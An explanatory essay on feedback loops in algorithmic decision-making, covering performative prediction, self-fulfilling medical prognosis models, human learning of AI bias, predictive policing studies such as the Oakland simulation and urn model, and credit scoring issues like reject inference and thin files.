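Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues gave feedback loops a general mathematical form in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Standard machine learning assumes that data come from a fixed distribution, written D. Perdomo and colleagues replace D with D(θ), where θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, so the data depend on which model the organisation uses. They call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict.

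Their biased coin example can be recast as two groups of people. Without predictions, 70% of group A and 30% of group B would have some outcome, such as missing a payment. Suppose that acting on a prediction moves a group's figure from this starting point further away from 50%, by a fifth of the gap between the prediction and 50%. A model trained on the original data predicts 70% and 30%. Once the organisation acts on these predictions, the true figures become 74% and 26%. A retrained model predicts those figures, and acting on them moves the outcomes to 74.8% and 25.2%. With further retraining, the figures settle at 75% and 25%.

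The final model is performatively stable, meaning it is the best model for the data it produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. Its predictions are correct, so an auditor who checked only their accuracy would find nothing wrong. But the gap between the groups has grown from 40 percentage points to 50, and the extra ten points exist only because the organisation acted on the predictions.

A stable model does not necessarily make the smallest errors either. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively optimal if it has the lowest average error when each model is judged on the data it produces. In this example, the optimal model predicts about 83% and 17%, while the true figures become about 77% and 23%. It exaggerates the difference between the groups, but its average squared error is still lower than the stable model's (0.183 compared with 0.188) because it makes people's outcomes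 more predictable. The optimal model is worse for members of group A, who miss more payments under it. Neither definition measures whether the outcomes are good for the people affected.

Repeated retraining does not always lead to a stable model, meaning one that further retraining would not change. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does when the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. Under similar conditions, the stable model is also close to the optimal one. In one of their counterexamples, an event happens only if the model predicts that it is unlikely, so each round of retraining reverses the previous prediction. Traffic forecasts can have a similar effect when drivers crowd onto the recommended road.

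More recently, Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that stability is easier to reach than this suggests. Retraining can settle even when a model strongly influences outcomes, provided that large predictions are suitably penalized and some part of the outcome does not depend on the model. Hardt calls that part the stable signal and gives the quality of a video as an example.

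But a stable signal does not guarantee equal treatment. In Hardt's equations, the strength of the feedback can vary between people. Suppose that two groups have the same stable signal of 10, and that feedback adds nothing in the first group but half of the previous prediction in the second. Without a penalty, the predictions settle at 10 for the first group and 20 for the second. The stable signal could also contain prejudice. If officials always record more errors for one group, whatever the model predicts, their suspicion becomes part of the stable signal in the equations.

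### A model that nobody retrains

A feedback loop can form even if an organisation never retrains its model. No new cases would enter the training data, but the model's decisions could still change who applies, what applicants are like or what the organisation records about them. For example, if a fixed formula counts previous investigations as a risk factor, people who were investigated because it flagged them would get higher scores the next time.

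A fixed model can also change the outcomes that people use to judge it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a hospital that offers radiotherapy to everyone with a certain late-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, the hospital starts using a model that predicts survival and treats only the patients with the best prospects, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn treatment from the patients who would benefit most.

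Suppose that 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% of those with fast-growing tumours used to survive for six months. After the change, the figures might be 60% and 25%. The model now separates survivors from non-survivors better, because it has led the hospital to lower the second group's chances of survival. If the hospital takes this as evidence that the model works and keeps using it, the evaluation completes the feedback loop, even if the model is never retrained. If nobody looks at the results, the model still harms patients, but there is no feedback loop by the definition used here.

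Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove, for the simple setting they study, that a model whose predicted probabilities are correct both before and after doctors start using it cannot have been useful for treatment decisions. If it had changed anyone's outcome, some of its original predictions would have become wrong. A model can therefore become less accurate because it helped patients, for instance if doctors prevent the heart attacks it predicted.

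Fixed models can also fail to reflect improvements in treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a rule that denies an artificial lung treatment to patients with less than a 10% predicted chance of survival. If the treatment later improves enough to save some of these patients, the hospital will not find out, because it no longer treats anyone in that group.

### People who learn from the model

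Many organisations have a person review a model's recommendations, partly to catch its mistakes. This works less well if the reviewers gradually adopt the model's bias. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) used a series of experiments with 1,401 participants to test whether people do this.

In the main experiment, 50 people each looked at 100 sets of 12 faces and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time. Glickman and Sharot trained an image-recognition model on these answers and gave it 300 new sets, again half sad and half happy. The model classified 65% of them as "more sad".

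The model exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. In an extreme version of the test, the researchers trained it on random labels, 53% of which were "more sad". The faces then didn't help predict the labels, so the model's best strategy was to always choose the more common answer, and it labelled every set "more sad". When the labels were accurate apart from a 3% bias, the model's bias stayed at 3%. A model trained on the decisions of inspectors who share a slight prejudice but otherwise often disagree could therefore be more biased than they are.

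A new group of 50 people then did the task with the model. For each set, they gave their own answer, saw the model's, and could change their mind. Before they started working with the model, they had chosen "more sad" 49.9% of the time. Once they were working with it, their initial answers rose from 50.7% "more sad" in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last. They gave these answers before seeing the model's answer for that set, so they had learned the bias rather than just deferring to the model case by case.

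People who instead saw other humans' answers showed no significant increase, partly because those answers were less biased. The label also mattered. When the researchers presented the model's answers as another person's, participants reached only 55.3%. In a related experiment, people underestimated how much a biased algorithm had influenced them.

In another experiment, on social stereotypes, Glickman and Sharot asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for pictures of financial managers, and 85% of the results showed White men. Participants chose which of six people of different races and genders was most likely to be a financial manager. They picked the White man 32.4% of the time before seeing the generated pictures and 38.2% afterwards. A control group that looked at abstract patterns showed no such increase.

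A feedback loop can also improve people's judgment. When participants estimated how many dots on a screen were moving to the right, working with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points, even though they answered before seeing its estimate.

The experiments tested how bias passes from people to a model and from the model to other people, but Glickman and Sharot did not train another model on the second group's answers. They also did not show how long the effect lasts, and their participants were paid online volunteers rather than trained caseworkers with access to a full file. An agency could check its own staff for the effect by regularly giving reviewers some files without scores. If the reviewers' judgments of those files moved towards the model's over time, the reviewers would no longer be an independent check on the model, and any labels they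 produced would carry its bias into the next version.

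## Predictive policing: how patrols produce the data that directs patrols

Police discover some crimes only because an officer is nearby, so the places they patrol affect which crimes they record. Place-based predictive policing uses those records to choose where officers patrol next. The best-known system is PredPol, which an American company of the same name launched in 2012. Other systems score people instead of places. Chicago's police, for example, kept a "heat list" of about 400 people they expected to be involved in violent crime.

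### How a place-based forecast works

PredPol divided a city into 500-by-500-foot boxes and forecast the number of incidents in each. Officers received a map of the boxes with the highest forecasts and patrolled them when they had time between calls. According to the company, the software used only the type, place and time of past incidents, and no information about race.

The method comes from research on earthquakes, which often trigger aftershocks nearby. A burglar who succeeds in one street may likewise return to it soon. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, tested the method with police in Los Angeles and Kent. The forecast for one box is:

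λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here λ(t) is the expected number of incidents per day at time t, and μ is the box's usual rate. Each past incident, at time tᵢ, adds a temporary increase that starts at θω and fades at a speed set by ω. If μ is 0.02 incidents a day, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1, a burglary adds 0.02 to the forecast, doubling it to 0.04. Ten days later the increase has shrunk to about 0.007.

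The formula does not include how long officers spent in the box. If they patrol it twice as much and record twice as many incidents as a result, the forecast rises just as it would if crime had doubled.

How much this matters depends on where the records come from. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes discovered incidents, which officers find on patrol, from reported incidents, which residents tell the police about. Someone whose house is burgled can call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. Drug possession rarely has a victim who would call, so the police record it mainly where they look for it.

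### The Oakland simulation

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac compared police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, with estimates of actual drug use. Nobody had measured drug use street by street, so they built an artificial population that matched the city's demographics and used a national health survey to estimate how many people in each area used drugs.

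Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but two largely non-White, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them. Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. Patrols following its predictions would have subjected Black people to targeted policing at about twice the rate of White people, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

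The algorithm produced that disparity without a feedback loop, just by reproducing the pattern in the existing records. To study feedback, Lum and Isaac ran a second simulation in which officers found 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. The extra incidents went into the data for the following days. The gap between the forecasts for targeted and untargeted areas grew, and the algorithm predicted with increasing confidence that most crime would happen in the places it had already chosen.

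Lum and Isaac assumed the 20% figure and did not measure how much more crime real patrols would find. They also placed drug crimes where drug users lived, although some people buy or use drugs elsewhere. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), where Lum and Isaac worked, replies in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. It adds that the feedback result does not depend on the drug-use estimates. Extra discoveries in targeted areas would make even representative records unrepresentative.

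PredPol's more serious objection was that it did not use drug offences, traffic citations or arrests in its forecasts. The Oakland simulation therefore shows what the algorithm would do with such data, rather than what the company's customers were doing.

### Balls in an urn

Ensign and colleagues explained the feedback mathematically with a much simpler model. A police force has one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn contains red balls for incidents recorded in A and black balls for those in B. Each day the force draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching area, and returns the ball to the urn. If the officer finds an incident, the force adds another ball of the same colour, but it learns nothing that day about the other area.

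Suppose the officer has the same chance of finding an incident in either area. If the urn contains 20 red balls and 10 black ones, the officer goes to A two-thirds of the time. On average, two-thirds of new balls will be red, so the original imbalance persists. The same happens when a city divides benefit checks in proportion to recorded errors.

Chance can still move the proportions, especially early on. A few lucky discoveries in B would add black balls, making later visits to B more likely. The share of red balls eventually settles at a random value, which follows a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of balls, here Beta(20, 10). The average outcome is 67% red, and about two-thirds of outcomes fall between 58% and 75%. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share from 0% to 100% is equally likely.

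More old records would not solve this problem. With 2,000 red balls and 1,000 black ones, the share would almost certainly stay close to 67%, so the extra data would only make the wrong answer more certain. An officer who chose an area by tossing a coin each day would eventually learn that the areas were the same.

#### When one area has slightly more crime

Now suppose the officer finds an incident on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. If the aim is to match patrols to crime, as Ensign and colleagues assume, A should receive about 48% of patrols and B about 52%.

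Let p be A's current share of the balls. The probability that the next new ball belongs to A is:

0.10p ÷ (0.10p + 0.11(1 − p))

If p is 50%, this comes to 47.6%, so A's share tends to fall. The result is below p at every value of p between 0 and 1, so the share keeps tending to fall, and the process can settle only when one area has all the balls. Ensign and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, B receives every patrol in the long run because it has one percentage point more crime.

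However, this outcome can take a very long time to arrive. A rough calculation with the same model shows that, starting from 100 balls of each colour, B would typically reach 90% of the balls only after the police had recorded several trillion incidents. If the rates were 10% and 20%, it would take about 9,000 incidents. The proof describes the eventual outcome, and a police force might replace its software long before then.

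Forgetting old incidents can speed the process up, because a few recent discoveries then make up more of the data. PredPol used a limited period of past records, so Ensign and colleagues also tested an urn in which each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing each day. They based the starting balls and crime rates on the Oakland data. The area with the most recorded incidents had 609, compared with 7 in a randomly chosen area, but its estimated rate of drug use was only about 1.6 times as high. It should have received 61% of patrols, but within 1,000 simulated days it was receiving practically all of them.

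#### Adding residents' reports

Residents can report crimes in an area that no officer visited, so the police get some information about both areas every day. In the urn model, these reports add balls of both colours whichever area the officer visits.

Suppose the crime rates are 10% in A and 20% in B, that residents' reports match these rates, and that reports and discoveries each have half the weight. A visit to A then adds an average of 0.10 balls for A and 0.10 for B. A visit to B adds 0.05 for A and 0.20 for B. The process settles when new balls arrive in the same proportions as those already in the urn. At that point, B has 73.2% of the balls but only 66.7% of the crime.

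The following table applies the same calculation to other weights.

| Incident rates in A and B | B's share of crime | B's patrols with 50% weight on reports | With 10% weight | With no reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 11% | 52.4% | 53.6% | 62.4% | 100% |
| 10% and 20% | 66.7% | 73.2% | 91.1% | 100% |

Reports therefore greatly weaken the feedback, and the starting data no longer affect the final result. If crime rates are equal, giving reports even a small weight eventually splits patrols evenly. But if the rates differ, the area with more crime still gets too many patrols unless the force ignores its officers' discoveries altogether.

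These results also rest on favorable assumptions about the police data. Ensign and colleagues assume that officers find incidents at the true rate once they arrive and that residents everywhere are equally likely to report a crime.

#### Correcting for the number of patrols

Ensign and colleagues correct for this by counting discoveries less often in places that officers visit more often. When the officer finds an incident, the force draws a second ball and adds a new one only if the two drawn balls have different colours.

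For example, suppose an officer spends 900 days in A, where the incident rate is 10%, and 100 days in B, where it is 20%. The officer finds about 90 incidents in A and 20 in B, so the raw records make A look 4.5 times as bad. The second draw keeps 10% of A's incidents and 90% of B's, leaving 9 and 18. B now correctly appears to have twice as much crime as A.

This discards most of the records. A force could instead keep every incident and divide each area's total by its share of patrols, which gives 100 for A and 200 for B. Both methods work like a benefits office counting errors per check rather than total errors. Residents' reports do not need this filter, because patrols do not determine where residents can report a crime.

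A police force can filter incidents before they reach the software, without changing the forecasting program. Ensign and colleagues tested this filter with PredPol's algorithm and the Oakland data, running each one-year simulation 300 times. Without the filter, the forecasts varied widely between runs and did not settle near the true crime rates, even when the data included many reports from residents. With it, they were still noisy but fluctuated around the true rates.

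The correction accounts for how often officers visit an area, but not for what they do there. If they search pedestrians in A and leave them alone in B, they will find more drugs per visit in A even if possession is equally common in both. The filtered data would still contain that difference.

### Records from unlawful policing

Some police records are false as well as unrepresentative. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) describes officers in New York who planted drugs on innocent people to meet arrest quotas, and commanders who persuaded victims not to file complaints so that serious crime would appear to fall. As a result, the records include crimes that never happened and omit some that did, and adjusting for patrol hours cannot correct either error.

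Richardson and colleagues found 13 American jurisdictions that had developed or used predictive policing while under investigation or court supervision for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal policing. In nine of these, data from the period of misconduct had been available to the predictive systems.

Richardson and colleagues found that records tainted by police misconduct went directly into Chicago's system. In New Orleans, they found an extremely high risk that this had happened or could happen. In Maricopa County, Arizona, they found extensive evidence of misconduct, but too little public information about the software to assess the effect. They also found few efforts by police or vendors to keep tainted records out. The study shows that such records were available but does not estimate how much they changed any forecast.

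### Forecasts based only on victims' reports

Vendors could avoid much of this feedback by using only crimes that victims report. Azavea, which created the HunchLab system, said its data on property and violent crime came from victims rather than arrests. With such data, patrols would no longer directly affect which crimes are recorded, but victims report crimes more often in some places than in others.

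Suppose residents report 20% of the 100 burglaries in one district and half of the 60 in another. The police will record 20 burglaries in the first district and 30 in the second. If they follow a forecast based on these reports, they will send more patrols to the district with fewer burglaries.

In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) simulated this problem using a survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia. The survey asked whether they had been victims of a crime and whether they had reported it, which gave estimates of victimization and reporting rates for each of the city's 19 urban districts. The researchers generated artificial crimes to match these rates, removed the unreported ones, and ran a PredPol-like model on the rest.

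The predicted hot spots moved from districts with high crime and low reporting to districts where residents reported more. Some places received too many patrols, and others too few. A simpler model based on average past crime had the same problem. Akpinar and colleagues generated the crimes with the same type of model they used for the forecasts, so the errors came from the missing reports rather than a poor choice of model.

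It is hard to predict which groups this would harm in another city. Akpinar and colleagues cite American research in which victims reported 44% of assaults where both victim and offender were Black, compared with 25% to 33% for other racial combinations. Low reporting is therefore not limited to Black neighbourhoods. Reporting also varies by crime. According to a 2018 national survey, victims reported 63% of robberies but 25% of rapes and sexual assaults.

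The Bogotá simulation did not include patrols, so it shows a bias in the data without a feedback loop. A loop could still form if policing changes people's willingness to call the police. *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018) cites a study of 26 large American cities in which a 10% increase in officers per resident went with a 1.54% increase in the reporting rate for household thefts. Policing can also discourage calls. Matthew Desmond and colleagues estimated that residents of Milwaukee's minority neighbourhoods made 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police officers beat Frank Jude, although Michael Zoorob later disputed that estimate.

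Police forces seldom have surveys detailed enough to correct for these differences. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) offers a more limited check by comparing an area's reporting pattern with those of areas with similar crime records. An unusual pattern gives auditors a reason to look more closely, but they cannot use it to work out how many crimes are missing.

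### Predictive policing compared with older methods in Baltimore

Police chose hot spots long before they had systems such as PredPol, often by mapping recent crimes and patrolling where they clustered. These maps can create a feedback loop too, so a city that stops using predictive software may go back to a method with the same weakness.

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* used crime records from Baltimore to compare PredPol's algorithm with two versions of hot spot mapping, one based on a month of records and the other on a year. Each simulation lasted 300 days and sent out either 40 or 400 officers. Some simulations used all crimes and others only aggravated assaults. Some included residents' reports, while others used only crimes that officers discovered. The researchers ran each of the eight combinations of these settings 20 times.

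PredPol detected the largest share of crimes on average in seven of the eight settings. It also had the smallest racial gap in six of them when the researchers compared each neighbourhood's share of police with its share of crime. But its patrols became more unevenly distributed between neighbourhoods in all eight settings, compared with six for the one-month maps and three for the one-year maps. By the last day, the one-year maps were the most accurate in six settings, although PredPol still had the better average.

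The direction of the racial bias depended on which crimes went into the data. The neighbourhoods to which PredPol most often sent too many police for their share of crime were mostly Black when the data covered aggravated assaults, but mostly White, including Mount Vernon and Canton, when it covered all crimes. Black neighbourhoods still received more police on average in most of the simulations. Because the bias varied with the data, a finding from Oakland's drug arrests may not hold for another city or another type of crime.

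The bias also fluctuated, whereas in the urn model it grows steadily. Real crime patterns changed during the year, and new reports sometimes drew patrols away from the areas they had focused on. The racial gap could then shrink for a while before growing in the other direction.

The simulation probably misses some of the bias that matters most. It treated Baltimore's recorded crimes as all the crimes that had happened. If police had recorded too much crime in Black neighbourhoods, heavy patrols there would have looked appropriate. The simulation also gave every crime the same 40% chance of being reported, which removed the differences in reporting that Akpinar and colleagues studied, and its patrols never prevented crime.

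### The Los Angeles field trial

Patrols are supposed to prevent crime, which could change how the loop works. If officers deter burglaries in a box, fewer will be recorded there, the forecast will fall and patrols will move elsewhere. Trial results are mixed. Akpinar and colleagues describe a trial in Pittsburgh where serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and officers made only four arrests during 20,000 hot spot patrols. A trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no significant reduction in crime.

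*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) used a trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department to look for racial bias. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers received a daily map of 20 boxes to patrol. PredPol's algorithm chose the boxes on about half of the days, selected at random, and a human crime analyst chose them on the rest. The officers did not know which kind of map they had. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

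Over 510 test days, Brantingham and colleagues compared arrests on the algorithm's days with arrests on the other days. The proportions of Black, Latino and White people among those arrested did not differ significantly, either across the divisions as a whole or inside the boxes. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on the algorithm's days, but those boxes also had more crime. Arrests per crime stayed about the same in two divisions and fell from 14.9% to 8.5% in the third, Foothill.

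This is useful evidence against the claim that PredPol's maps made arrests more racially unequal than the analysts' maps did. It is weaker evidence on whether the arrests were fair, because the comparison would show no difference if officers treated Black residents more harshly whichever maps they used. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that they had no data on stops and searches that did not end in arrest.

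The trial could not detect a feedback loop either. The maps alternated at random from day to day, so whatever officers recorded on days with one map would have been in the police files on days with the other. To detect a loop, a trial would need separate areas that used different methods for long enough to build up different records. A loop was also less likely because the trial covered burglary and car theft, which victims usually report themselves.

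Isaac, who had worked on the Oakland simulation, reanalysed the arrests and reached the opposite conclusion. Inside the boxes, arrests of Black people rose by 122% in the Southwest division and roughly tripled in Foothill on days when police used the algorithm. He calculated arrests per 100,000 residents for each racial group and found that the rates differed significantly.

That calculation only weakly supports his conclusion. He appears to have run the statistical test on these rates as though they were numbers of arrests. This can make a few arrests in a small group look like strong evidence, and Black people made up only 3.4% of Foothill's residents. Adjusting for population also makes little sense when comparing days in the same division, because the residents were the same on all of them. Isaac himself warned that the totals did not account for changes over time.

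His criticism of the data is more persuasive. Minor "quality of life" offences, such as loitering and drug possession, made up between 35% and 41% of arrests in the three divisions, although the algorithm forecast property crime. Officers sent to prevent burglaries can make arrests for other offences, and combining all arrests may hide what happens for the offences where officers have the most discretion. Both sides also had a stake in the question, since Brantingham and Mohler had co-founded PredPol.

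### What patrols do to the records

Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, came closer to observing the loop by studying what happened inside individual boxes. She used data from an unnamed American jurisdiction with more than a million residents. In November 2019, the jurisdiction added residential and commercial burglary to the crimes used to choose its daytime boxes. PredPol kept calculating the old boxes but stopped sending them to officers, so Jabri could compare boxes that officers had received before the change with similar boxes that they would have received afterward without it.

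Sending officers to a box reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes. There was weaker evidence that it increased recorded traffic incidents. The patrols also widened racial gaps in arrests. The gap for serious violent crime widened mainly because arrests of White people fell, while the gap for traffic incidents may have widened because arrests of Black people rose.

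These results suggest that the same patrol can have opposite effects on different records. If a patrol prevents burglaries and also finds more traffic incidents, it lowers the next forecast in a system that learns from burglaries and raises it in one that learns from traffic incidents. The jurisdiction did not use traffic incidents to choose its boxes, so the incidents its patrols found did not affect its forecasts. A department that added traffic incidents to its data could create this feedback without changing the algorithm.

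Researchers have observed parts of the loop in real police work. Forecasts change where officers go, and patrols change what the police record. Those records must then change later forecasts if the system uses them. But the runaway cycle, in which the crimes that patrols discover bring more and more patrols to the same area, has appeared only in models. None of these field studies followed a deployed system long enough to show such a cycle widening a racial gap.

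One reason is that independent researchers have had little data to study. The Markup (2021), an investigative news organisation, explained that vendors had not released their raw data. It obtained predictions that PredPol had sent to police departments and found persistent racial and income disparities between the neighbourhoods the software targeted and those it did not. This shows that the targeting was unequal, but not how much of the inequality came from feedback, since biased old records or differences in reported crime could produce the same pattern. To separate these causes, researchers would also need to know how long officers spent in each area and whether a patrol or a resident first identified each incident.

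### Which systems remain in use

The Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in 2020, and Santa Cruz, where the company started, banned predictive policing the same year. The company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023. Some of its technology and staff went to SoundThinking, which had already bought HunchLab and developed it into a patrol-planning product called ResourceRouter.

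Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban does not cover forecasts about places, so it largely fails to address the kind of loop the urn model describes.

In its February 2025 report *Automated Racism*, Amnesty International UK found that almost three-quarters of UK police forces used predictive systems. Prolific North's *Amnesty accuses Greater Manchester Police of “supercharging racism” with tech* reports that Amnesty counted at least 33 such forces, 32 of which had used systems that made predictions about places. Amnesty argues that predictive systems repeat the racial discrimination in past police data and has called for a ban.

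The count measures how widespread the systems are, but not how strong the feedback is in any one force. A map of burglaries reported by victims and a forecast trained on drug searches would both qualify as geographic prediction, although officers' own discoveries would affect the drug forecast far more.

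## Credit: how refusals and prices shape the next decision

A lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so its refusals leave a gap in its records. Approvals also affect later decisions, because the price of a loan can change the borrower's chance of repaying it, and repayment or default then changes the borrower's credit score.

A credit score predicts how likely someone is to fall behind on a debt. Lenders send payment records to credit bureaus, companies such as TransUnion that keep a file on each borrower. A model learns from past files to predict who will default, which usually means falling at least 90 days behind within about two years. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, list five main ingredients of American scores: the number of accounts, the length of credit history, past defaults, the share of available credit used, and the mix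 of loan types.

Scoring companies usually convert the prediction to a scale on which adding a fixed number of points always multiplies the odds of repayment by the same factor. Suppose 40 points double the odds. If 10 people repay for each one who defaults at a score of 600, then 20 repay for each defaulter at 640, and 40 at 680.

American credit scores leave out race because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a law from the 1970s, forbids lenders to treat applicants differently based on race, sex and certain other traits. The scores also leave out income, which correlates with some of those traits and which lenders check separately.

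### Guessing how refused applicants would have repaid

Lenders try to estimate whether refused applicants would have repaid, a practice called reject inference. The simplest method assumes that these applicants would have repaid as often as approved applicants with the same score.

Suppose 100 people with the same score apply for a loan. A loan officer approves 60 of them, and six default. If the 40 refused applicants had defaulted at the same 10% rate, there would have been four more defaults. But the true number might be 12 if the officer refused them for a good reason that nobody wrote down, such as an employer about to close, or two if the officer refused them out of prejudice. The bank's records are identical in both cases, so no method that uses only those records can tell which one occurred.

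A bank could raise its estimates of default risk for refused applicants on the theory that its officers usually have good reasons for refusing them. If the officers were prejudiced, the higher estimates would reflect their prejudice, and a model trained on data that included those estimates would learn it. The bank could instead approve a few of these applicants at random and see whether they repay, but it would have to pay for the defaults.

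Blattner and Nelson used TransUnion files on 50 million Americans from 2009 to 2017 to check whether people refused a mortgage later defaulted on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan. More than 90% of applicants had at least one loan on file. Among approved applicants, default on these other debts predicted mortgage default well. Nobody could confirm that this also held for refused applicants, who had no mortgage to pay alongside their other bills.

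They also used a natural experiment. US regulators periodically examine whether banks meet the credit needs of their local communities, and banks lend more shortly before an examination. If an examination leads to ten extra loans and three extra defaults, the default rate among people who only just qualified is about 30%. The actual estimates, which came from refinancing loans, were 6.9% for minority borrowers and 6.3% for others.

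If the banks had held minority applicants to a stricter standard, the minority applicants who barely qualified should have been safer borrowers than the non-minority applicants who barely qualified. Blattner and Nelson found no sign that they were. But this result applies only to people near the approval threshold, and a bank can apply the same standard to everyone while judging some applicants much less accurately than others.

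### Thin files

A credit score that is biased against a group makes its members look riskier, on average, than they are. A noisy score makes some members look too risky and others too safe, and these errors may cancel out across the group.

Blattner and Nelson found that credit scores were noisier for minority and low-income mortgage applicants. They measured accuracy as the chance that a score ranks a random person who repays above a random person who defaults, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. This measure was 7% lower for minority applicants than for other applicants, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

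Noisy credit scores can lead a lender to refuse people even when the scores aren't biased, because a lender that knows a score is unreliable will give more weight to the group's average. Suppose two groups both have an average creditworthiness of 600, and the lender requires 680. One applicant from each group scores 720. If scores in the first group are reliable, the lender might give the score 80% of the weight and the average 20%, for an estimate of 696. If scores in the second group are less reliable, the lender might give the score and the average 50% each, for an estimate of 660. The lender approves the first applicant and refuses the second.

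Noise also helps some applicants. Those with bad scores benefit when the lender discounts the score, and a group whose average is above the threshold may get more approvals. But banks in this market approved only about 35% of minority applicants, compared with more than half of the others, so minority applicants close to their group's average were usually refused.

Borrowers with the same credit score can default at different rates in different groups. Blattner and Nelson showed in simulations that noise alone can produce this pattern if the groups' underlying risks differ. Researchers already knew about the pattern and had often taken it as evidence of bias.

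#### Where the noise comes from

To test whether the scoring method caused the accuracy gap, Blattner and Nelson built their own models from the files of about 365,000 mortgage applicants. They trained separate models for each group, then gave minority and low-income applicants more weight in the training data. Neither approach changed the gap much, even with advanced machine learning.

Differences in the contents of the files accounted for more of the accuracy gap, about half. A "thin" file contains few accounts or a short history. Accuracy was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14, and minority consumers were about twice as likely to have only one or two. They were also more likely to have a past default on file, which made later defaults harder to predict.

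The rest of the gap was mainly among people who had never defaulted. Some of their files might have been incomplete because some lenders do not report to the main bureaus, but adding payday loan records did not help. Blattner and Nelson found some evidence for another explanation, that unstable incomes make a first default harder to predict. They call all these problems "data bias", although the errors can go in either direction.

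They then used a model of the mortgage market to estimate what would happen if scores were equally precise for everyone. The approval rate for minority applicants would rise by 8 percentage points, closing about half of the gap with other applicants. Almost half of the increase would come from correcting mistaken refusals. For low-income applicants, the approval gap would shrink by only 0.8 points, partly because better information would also expose some bad risks. These estimates assume that competition eliminates lenders' profits and that nothing else about the applicants changes.

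Thin files can also create a feedback loop. Someone who cannot get credit has no chance to build a repayment record, so the file stays thin and the next lender has as little information as the last. Blattner and Nelson suggest that unequal access to credit could persist this way, but they did not follow people through repeated refusals to measure it. If they are right, a better algorithm would not be enough, and people with thin files would need other ways to show they pay their bills.

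### Who gains from machine learning

More accurate predictions of default leave some borrowers better off and others worse off. Suppose an old model gives everyone in two groups of 100 people a default risk of 6%. A new model correctly splits them into people with a 4% risk and people with an 8% risk. If 40 people in group A and 60 in group B are low-risk, the average prediction becomes 6.4% in A and 5.6% in B. A lender that prices by risk will now charge group A more on average, and group B less.

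Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal?*, predicted default on US mortgages with traditional and machine-learning models. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from machine learning. In a simplified model of the mortgage market, machine learning increased differences in interest rates both between and within groups.

A machine-learning model could cause this by working out someone's race from a combination of permitted inputs, or by finding more complicated relationships between those inputs and default. Fuster and colleagues attribute most of the change to the second explanation, so hiding race from the model more effectively would not prevent most of it.

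The effect on approvals was more favourable. In a VoxEU column about an earlier version of the study, the researchers reported that machine learning helped disadvantaged groups get mortgages but made interest rates more unequal. Some Black applicants whom the old model would have refused could now borrow, while others who would have got a loan anyway would pay more. Whether the technology is good for Black applicants as a group depends on how one weighs these two effects. The researchers simulated lenders' decisions rather than observing lenders that had switched to machine learning.

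### When a high price makes default more likely

Lenders charge risky borrowers more to cover expected losses. But a higher rate raises the monthly payment, which can cause some of the defaults the rate was meant to cover. On a five-year loan of $10,000, the payment is about $203 a month at 8% interest and $265 at 20%.

There is good evidence that the size of the payment affects whether borrowers fall behind. Andreas Fuster and Paul Willen studied American mortgages whose rates had dropped automatically, and estimated in 2017 that halving the payment cut the risk of falling behind by about 55%. The rates fell for reasons unrelated to how risky each borrower was, which is important because borrowers who pay lower rates are often safer to begin with.

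This example shows how the loop could work. A lender makes one-year loans, loses the whole amount when someone defaults, and needs an overall return of 5%. It must charge borrowers 16.7% interest if their default risk is 10%, and 23.5% if it is 15%. Suppose each extra percentage point of interest adds 0.4 percentage points to the default risk.

Groups A and B both have a true default risk of 10% at the lower rate, but the model wrongly predicts 15% for A. The lender therefore charges A 23.5% interest, and 12.7% of the group default. Anyone checking the prediction against these defaults would find an error of 2.3 percentage points instead of 5, because the higher rate itself raised defaults by 2.7 points.

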